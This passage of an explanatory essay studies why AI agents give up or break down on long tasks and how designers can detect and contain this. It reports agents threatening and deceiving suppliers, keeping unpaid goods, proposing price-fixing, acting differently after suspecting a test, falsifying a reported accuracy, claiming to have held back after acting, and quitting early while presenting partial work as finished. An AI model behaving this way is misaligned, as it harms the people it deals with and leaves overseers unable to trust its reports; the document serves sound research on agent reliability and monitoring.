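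The announcement had no effect on the simulation, which kept charging $2 a day. The agent thought the charges were theft and reported them to the FBI. When it received the automatic message to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that it would do nothing more. In later replies it cited criminal law and the laws of physics, and in one it said only that it was now silent. By its own count, the agent had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

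Many of the other failures began with the same mistake. Agents tried to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in the supplier's email, although the goods could arrive later that day. Waiting a few hours would have been enough. Instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent the supplier daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini looked for someone who could sort out the delivery, and later began describing its tool calls in plain text instead of making them, which continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

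Full memory does not seem to explain the breakdowns. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history, though it could also save notes. If a full memory were the cause, agents should have stopped selling soon after theirs filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after that point, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before it. Across nine models, the correlation between the date memory filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

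A full memory therefore probably does not explain the breakdowns by itself. But nine averages are too few to rule out even a strong link between the two, and an important email can drop out of an agent's memory long after that memory first fills up.

### Newer models in the same business

All of those models came out in early 2025 or earlier. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* starts newer models with the same $500 and scores them on their bank balance after a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

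The two versions of the test differ too much to compare scores directly, but a model that usually gave up in the first few weeks could not average such sums. A model can still have a high average if it occasionally collapses. If one of GPT-6 Astra's five runs had ended with nothing, the other four would have needed to average about $19,400 to produce the same overall average. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so even an agent that keeps going all year may be running the business poorly.

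Andon Labs tested three models in September 2026, and the problems it highlights come from pursuing profit too hard. All three models deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

### Stopping early on long tasks

Newer models still stop early on other tasks. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2026 on 1,050 simulated business tasks, such as reconciling invoices, booking transport and publishing documents. It sorted the tasks into five groups by how much text a correct solution exchanges with its tools. Each agent could make more tool calls than a correct solution needed. On average, agents met 90.4% of a task's separate goals in the group with the least text and 46.8% in the group with the most.

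In the largest group, 742 of the 1,050 runs ended with the agent submitting an unsuccessful final answer. The table shows how often agents did this with less than a quarter of the goals achieved and more than half of their tool calls left.

| Size of task, in tokens | Share of unsuccessful answers with complete records | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128,000 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
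| 256,000 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512,000 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1 million | 54.0% | 36.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was an extreme case. When it submitted an unsuccessful answer to one of the largest tasks, it had typically achieved about 1% of the goals and still had 96% of its calls left. Grok 4.6, by contrast, completed 52.4% of the largest tasks. In one, it made all 256 bookings over 3,571 tool attempts, 170 of which produced errors.

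In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to publish 81 pages. It submitted a final answer after publishing 11, having used 172 of its 1,715 permitted attempts. When the software prompted it to confirm, it submitted again without doing more work. Lost memory cannot explain this, because the software had not yet shortened the record of the agent's work.

The software around a model can greatly affect how many tasks it completes. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 9 of 50 finance tasks in the main setup, but 42 of the same 50 when Liu and colleagues ran it in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. They changed the tools, the connection to the model and the handling of memory together, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

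An agent could end its work by accident in some software. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 popular agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Several treat a reply without a tool call as the final answer. If a model describes its second step instead of taking it, the run ends, and the agent seems to have declared the job finished after one step. On Vending-Bench, o3-mini made this kind of mistake hundreds of times, but an automatic message kept its run going.

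In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 attempts at programming, web research and document tasks. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of attempts that ended before the model had completed the first part of the task was 1% on short tasks and 25% on tasks that would take a person two hours or more. For DeepSeek V3, it rose from 2% to 11%. The models probably chose to stop less often than this, because the software also cut off agents that repeated themselves, used too much text or kept replying without using a tool.

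Khanal and colleagues also counted "meltdowns", which they found in 19% of DeepSeek V3's attempts at the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. They recorded a meltdown when the variety in an agent's last five tool calls rose above a threshold, which takes at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that was working well could cross the threshold by searching the web, reading a file, writing an answer and running a test, while an agent stuck repeating the same call would not. The meltdown rates are therefore poor evidence of quitting, and both models were among the best at completing the longest tasks.

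### Mistakes about whether the work is done

Some agents may stop because they wrongly think they have finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents partway through tasks. Under the comparison method, the agents stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs. When they had to give evidence that they had finished, they never stopped too early.

That zero partly follows from the rule, which blocks unsupported stops, so it does not prove that the agents had believed they were finished. Preventing an early stop also does not guarantee that the agent finishes the task. On three new kinds of fault, the rule cut early stops from 6 of 18 to none but raised properly completed tasks only from 30 to 31 of 36.

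Agents are often bad at checking their own work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 research projects by eight combinations of model and software. They found 45 kinds of failure and concluded that the agents shared one underlying weakness: they did not compare what they had produced with what they had found. For example, an agent might report a result that its own code did not produce. Such an agent could easily submit 11 pages as a complete set of 81.

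### Suspecting a simulation

An agent might also work less hard if it thinks its environment isn't real. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about a post by Andon Labs, the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It bargained weakly, and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices.

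Caution could explain this as well as indifference could. The test includes suppliers that cheat or go bankrupt, and small orders limit the loss when they do. We cannot tell whether suspecting a test affected the model's score without a comparison to runs in which the same model did not suspect one.

An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, also wrote about being in a simulation, but it was very active. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a version of the test with competing agents, in which Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Claude Opus 4.8 did. It was also the only model to propose fixing prices.

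Fable 5 used the simulation as a reason to cut corners. For instance, it decided it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. This fits the theory quite well. Paying a simulated customer helps nobody, but the final bank balance counts towards the score whether or not the money is real. An agent that cares about both real people and its score would therefore treat simulated customers worse than real ones, but still work hard for profit.

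### Do these agents behave as the theory predicts?

The Sonnet agent that closed its business looks most like collapse. If the business had ceased to exist, refusing to act would have been as good as any other choice. But the daily charges were evidence that the simulation was still running. Even at a 1% chance that the goods had arrived and would bring a $100 profit, checking its storage was worth about $1 and cost no money. The agent formed a false belief and then became incoherent.

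An agent can recover after concluding that it has failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and it produced little of use for hundreds of messages. It then reread a delivery email and inferred from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It restocked and made some sales.

The o3-mini agent had a different problem. It repeatedly stated a sensible next step, which was to move on to the next day, but never took it. This failure to carry out its own plan is a breakdown in the strict sense.

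Early stopping on long tasks is harder to classify, because it could be the best choice for an agent that dislikes effort. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each page right, the job succeeds only if every page is right, and each page takes effort worth 0.6% of the value of success. An eight-page job has a 92% chance of success and takes effort worth about 5% of that value, so the agent does it. An 81-page job has a 44% chance of success and takes effort worth about 49%, so the agent declines.

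But this agent would give up before it started. If it had already completed 11 pages correctly, it would have a 49% chance of success on the other 70 for an effort of 42%, so it would carry on. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11 pages, so the explanation works only if those pages had made the job look harder than expected. Gemini 3.8 Flash fits the explanation better, because it often did almost nothing on the largest tasks.

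Agents did not usually abandon a goal after a setback. After failing one of Liu and colleagues' checks, they did not resubmit the goal in 5.4% of cases in the smallest group and 10.1% in the largest. These figures would probably be much higher if agents tended to decide after a failure that a goal was hopeless.

A habit from training could explain the early stops equally well. A model trained mostly on short tasks, or rewarded for answers that merely looked complete, could have learned to submit after a certain amount of work without needing to believe anything about the task. Similarly, the models that graded themselves could learn to give top marks without believing their summaries were good.

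In one experiment, Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 fee. GPT-4o mini did not sell more, and tended to wait for the next day instead of trading. Without the fee, an idle agent keeps its whole $500, so waiting could be the best choice for an agent that expects to lose money by trading. The model could also have been stuck in a loop without any such reasoning, and five runs with an old model cannot show which explanation is right.

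### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could give many copies of an agent the same long task and randomly assign each copy a message. The message might say that the task is impossible, that somebody has already finished it, or that it is only a simulation. A control group would get a neutral message of the same length. The researchers could then compare tool calls and completed goals across the groups to see whether the belief reduced effort.

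For agents that have already stopped, researchers could try two changes separately. The table gives the most likely results.

| Why the agent stopped | If researchers show it the unfinished work | If they raise the reward for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping was its best option | It stops again, unless it learns something new | It resumes once the reward is high enough |
| It wrongly thought it had finished | It resumes | It stays stopped until something makes it check |
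| It had a habit of submitting early | It may do a little more, then submit again | Little changes without further training |
| It had become incoherent | Its response is hard to predict | Its response is hard to predict |

Liu and colleagues asked for confirmation in neutral terms, without pointing out the 70 missing pages, so their request was not a test of this kind.

If a user tells a model that a task is impossible or already finished, the model may take this as a polite request to stop and reduce its effort out of obedience. To avoid this, researchers could let the agent find the information in a file instead, or add an instruction to try anyway. They could also train copies of the model on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did to change what a model believed about its grader.

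## How designers can limit the harm when an agent stops

When an agent stops working, problems such as a backlog of parcels may build up long before anyone knows why it stopped. Some remedies suit only one kind of collapse. Aspiration-based agents have less reason to keep checking a finished task, and a utility function defined over the agent's model of the world weakens the motive for wireheading. Mapping an agent's old model to its new one can preserve its goal through an ontological crisis, and the goal of being shut down gives a dangerous AI a reason to switch itself off. Designers also need measures that still help if they expected the wrong problem.

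### Fallback rules

An agent can use a fallback rule when its objective gives it no basis for choosing between actions. The office robot's software could compare the scores of its available actions and apply the rule if they are nearly equal or if any score is missing. The robot might then finish the delivery in progress and return to its dock, ask its supervisor what to do, or go back to the last goal that worked, such as counting parcels even on a day when the official count is void.

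A person can understand an unexpected situation, but may be asleep when it happens. A safe default works even when nobody is available, but designers have to choose it in advance. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) combines the two by setting a deadline for human approval and applying a predefined default if nobody answers. A robot that returns to its last working goal can keep moving parcels, but that goal may be wrong for the same reason the robot abandoned it.

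Designers can also give an agent several fallbacks to try in order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot that has no acceptable action first tries to stop safely. If that fails, it tries reversing to the last position where it had an acceptable action, then searching for new plans, and finally handing control to a person. The paper recommends that developers report how often robots use these fallbacks, because a robot that constantly stops may avoid collisions without being useful.

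The rule needs some tolerance, since even slight doubt that the count is void breaks an exact tie. If delivering is worth 17 parcels on a normal day and rescanning is worth nothing, a tolerance of half a parcel triggers the rule once the robot is about 97% sure that the count is void. Delivering is still the best action then, so the rule may stop useful work. The rule also doesn't trigger for the robot that has learned to rescan labels, because its scores of 500 and 17 are too far apart.

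### When the default causes the harm

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging the person about 20 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). Cruise told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the manoeuvre was meant to minimise safety risks and disruption after a collision (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report*). Cruise changed the software on 950 vehicles and told the regulator that the updated software would have kept the car where it was.

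A default that is right on average can still do serious harm in a case the agent does not recognise. Suppose a car that stays put after a crash has a 2% chance of being hit by another car, and pulling over cuts this to 0.5%. If dragging a person trapped under the car would cause injuries as bad as those from a second collision, pulling over is the better default unless more than 1.5% of crashes leave somebody under the car. A car that could detect a trapped person would not need one default for every crash.

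*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that chooses a fallback to suit the situation. A drone in trouble might look for an empty, flat roof to land on. The model that reads the drone's camera images sometimes proposes unsafe places, so the system must also identify areas to avoid.

### Planting the critical belief in a simulation

Designers can test for collapse by running copies of the agent in a simulation, giving some the critical belief and others a neutral message, and comparing how they behave. For the office robot, they might post a notice that the count is void, or let the scanner accept an old label twice. They also need to watch what the robot does if it stops delivering, because an idle robot is much less dangerous than one that locks the mail room to protect its scanner.

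The test works only if the agent believes the planted fact strongly enough. The robot that counts its battery use gives up only when it is about 97% sure that the count is void, so a test that makes it only 90% sure would miss the problem. An agent that realizes a notice is fake may pass only because it ignores the notice. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, suspected that its vending business was a test.

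An agent that passes every test can still fail on a fact that nobody thought of. If 300 facts drawn at random from a list cause no failures, designers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the facts on that list would cause one. They learn much less about facts missing from the list. Combinations of facts are also hard to test, because 20 facts that may each be true or false give more than a million cases. Turchin and Denkenberger expect complete testing to become intractable as AIs grow more complex, and suggest that some philosophical landmines may be too complex for people to imagine.

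An agent in an unfamiliar situation may also keep its skills but pursue the wrong objective, as Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey showed with trained agents in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

One proposal is to stop an agent whenever its surroundings look unlike its training. In the online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, a participant imagined a factory robot that opens an emergency exit while retrieving a dropped part. A program that has learned to compress images of the factory does badly on images of the daylight outside, which triggers a simpler controller that stops the robot. Another participant replied that images of a new machine on the factory floor might compress quite well even though the machine leads the robot astray.

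### Detecting a breakdown while the agent works

The meltdown detector that Khanal and colleagues proposed in 2026 measures the disorder of an agent's last five tool calls. If *p*ᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool *i*, the disorder in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The detector raises an alarm when *H* exceeds 1.711 and is higher than it was five calls earlier. Khanal and colleagues set this threshold using 1,590 attempts at short tasks.

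| Last five tool calls | Disorder, in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used three times and twice | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, used twice, twice and once | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

Khanal and colleagues have not yet published how often the alarms are right, but their other results show some are false or at least unnecessary. On tasks that would take a person 5 to 30 minutes, the detector flagged 10% of DeepSeek V3's attempts, but only about 7% of the model's attempts failed. So at least about three in ten alarms came from attempts that succeeded. Khanal and colleagues advise against abandoning a flagged task and suggest saving the work and continuing from the last verified point with a fresh memory, but they have not tested this.

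The detector can miss repeated calls, so designers can add a separate check for them. *NetAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that configure computer networks, flags four identical commands in a row, ten consecutive steps of pure diagnosis, and work that an agent submits with a score below 30%. A monitor in real use would need a substitute for that score.

An agent that quietly gives up may show neither disorder nor repetition. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated customer-service work by agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model. In 530 of 596 failed runs, they found no step that had put the goal out of reach, and the agent had stopped while it could still have succeeded.

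Naagarajan and Streif's monitor compares the model's internal activity before each action with its activity in successful runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, it ranks the failed one as more suspicious about 79% of the time, compared with 67% for a detector of repeated behaviour and 50% for guessing. But failures are often rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of successful runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it catches about 32 failures and raises 95 false alarms. If only 10 fail, it catches about 6 and raises 99 false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

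Simple checks of the finished work can catch more failures than a statistical monitor, with fewer false alarms. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tried a five-line program that tests whether an agent's last step is empty or only a tool call. It caught all seven silent stops in 30 runs, with no false alarms. In another set of runs, checks that recalculated totals and looked for missing steps caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 good runs. A statistical monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 good runs. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in that set, but they still caught 93% of failures in 120 new runs.

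Such checks work only if designers can list what finished work must contain. Designers could easily have done this for the agent that submitted 11 of 81 pages, but it is harder for an open-ended research project.

Detecting a problem helps only if it leads to a useful response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. In a third of them, something detected the problem, but the response never removed the error. Dubey had more success by returning flagged runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts. Retrying from there fixed 16% of the wrong results, or 45% when the agent was also told which check had failed. The second method raised overall success from 52% to 73%, though on fairly simple tasks.

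### Stopping too soon or pressing on

Making agents less likely to quit can also make them carry on when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes how GPT-5, asked to ensure that a proposal was accepted, deleted the section on the proposal's weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%.

How readily an agent should ask a person before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for interrupting a person, and the person always catches the mistake. If the agent would lose 500 points for a wrong payment, it should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. If it could undo the payment and lose only 10 points, it should ask only when that chance is above 50%.

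*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well agents can tell when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one planted detail, so that the agent should do the work in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. For example, a document's own data might list it as the 2024 version while an official register lists 2025. An agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets 0%, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%.

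Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Thirteen models scored below 50%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of those they should not have done. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting.

The tasks where agents should have held back ended in four ways:

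| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Refused or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action, but did not explain that there was a problem | 17.8% |
| Carried on | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Models were no more careful when a task involved changing something in the environment. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

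In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, the agent had already seen the evidence and continued anyway. Showing an agent a critical fact therefore does not guarantee that the fact will affect its behaviour, which is another reason to be careful when interpreting tests with planted beliefs.

These results suggest that pressing on was the more common fault, but they do not measure how often agents quit needlessly, because an agent that failed a task it should have done may have either refused it or lacked the skill. Models released since the test may do better. But models that were good at acting were not reliably good at holding back, so developers need to test both.

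### When other people depend on the agent

An agent can cause harm just by stopping. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

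A fallback that works for one agent can therefore fail for a fleet. If 100 cars ask for help at the same moment, and five operators each need two minutes per car, the last car waits 40 minutes. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could cause obstructions in an earthquake, flood or fire.

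The cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that operators might have to move some robotaxis before others could leave, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo also planned an update to make the cars more decisive at dark intersections.

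Turchin and Denkenberger warn that if a very powerful AI halted, the infrastructure it controlled might shut down while its robots kept running unsupervised, and military drones among them could start a war. They suggest a "safe mode" for recovering from faults, or a less centralised design, though separate AIs might come into conflict.

Adding identical copies of an agent gives little protection against collapse. If two robots each have a 1% chance of breaking down for unrelated reasons, both break down only 0.01% of the time. But if they have the same objective and both read that the count is void, both stop. A backup should therefore work differently, and could be a simple machine that follows a fixed delivery route without counting anything, or a porter with a trolley.

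Designers also have to choose what triggers the backup. The office robot could send a signal every ten minutes, but a robot scanning one label all day would still send it. Confirmations from the people who receive the parcels would be better evidence that the robot is doing its job.

To take over from an agent, the next worker needs a record of what the agent has finished, what remains and where everything is. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a real fallback from passing on the problem. When a hospital's registration system fails, an agent can keep registration moving by taking a patient's name verbally and storing the details locally, but not by only apologising for the wait.

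People also need practice to take over from the robot. If it has done every round for two years, the porters may no longer know the route. A porter could do the round on one working day in 20, which would give up about 5% of the labour the robot saves.

The table matches each kind of collapse with a suitable measure and its main cost.

| Kind of collapse | Measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat objective | A safe default, then a request for guidance | Lost work and staff time, and harm if the default is wrong |
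| Undefined objective | A limit on utility, with a fallback if scores are still missing | Little concern for gains near the limit |
| Endless checking of a finished goal | An aspiration-based design | A small accepted chance of failure |
| Wireheading | Model-based utility and a protected evaluator | Difficulty connecting the goal to the agent's model |
| Unwanted self-shutdown | Reward totals that favour finishing the task | More design work, and a risk that the agent stalls instead |
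| Ontological crisis | A map from the old model to the new one, with questions about unclear cases | Heavy computation, and harm if the translation is bad |
| Getting stuck in one behaviour | Exploration under a mentor | The mentor's time and some wasted steps |
| Breakdown of a language-model agent | Checks of the finished work, then a return to the last good step | Extra computation, and checks that someone has to write for each task |
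| A sudden halt that affects others | A different kind of backup and a practised handover | A second system and regular training |
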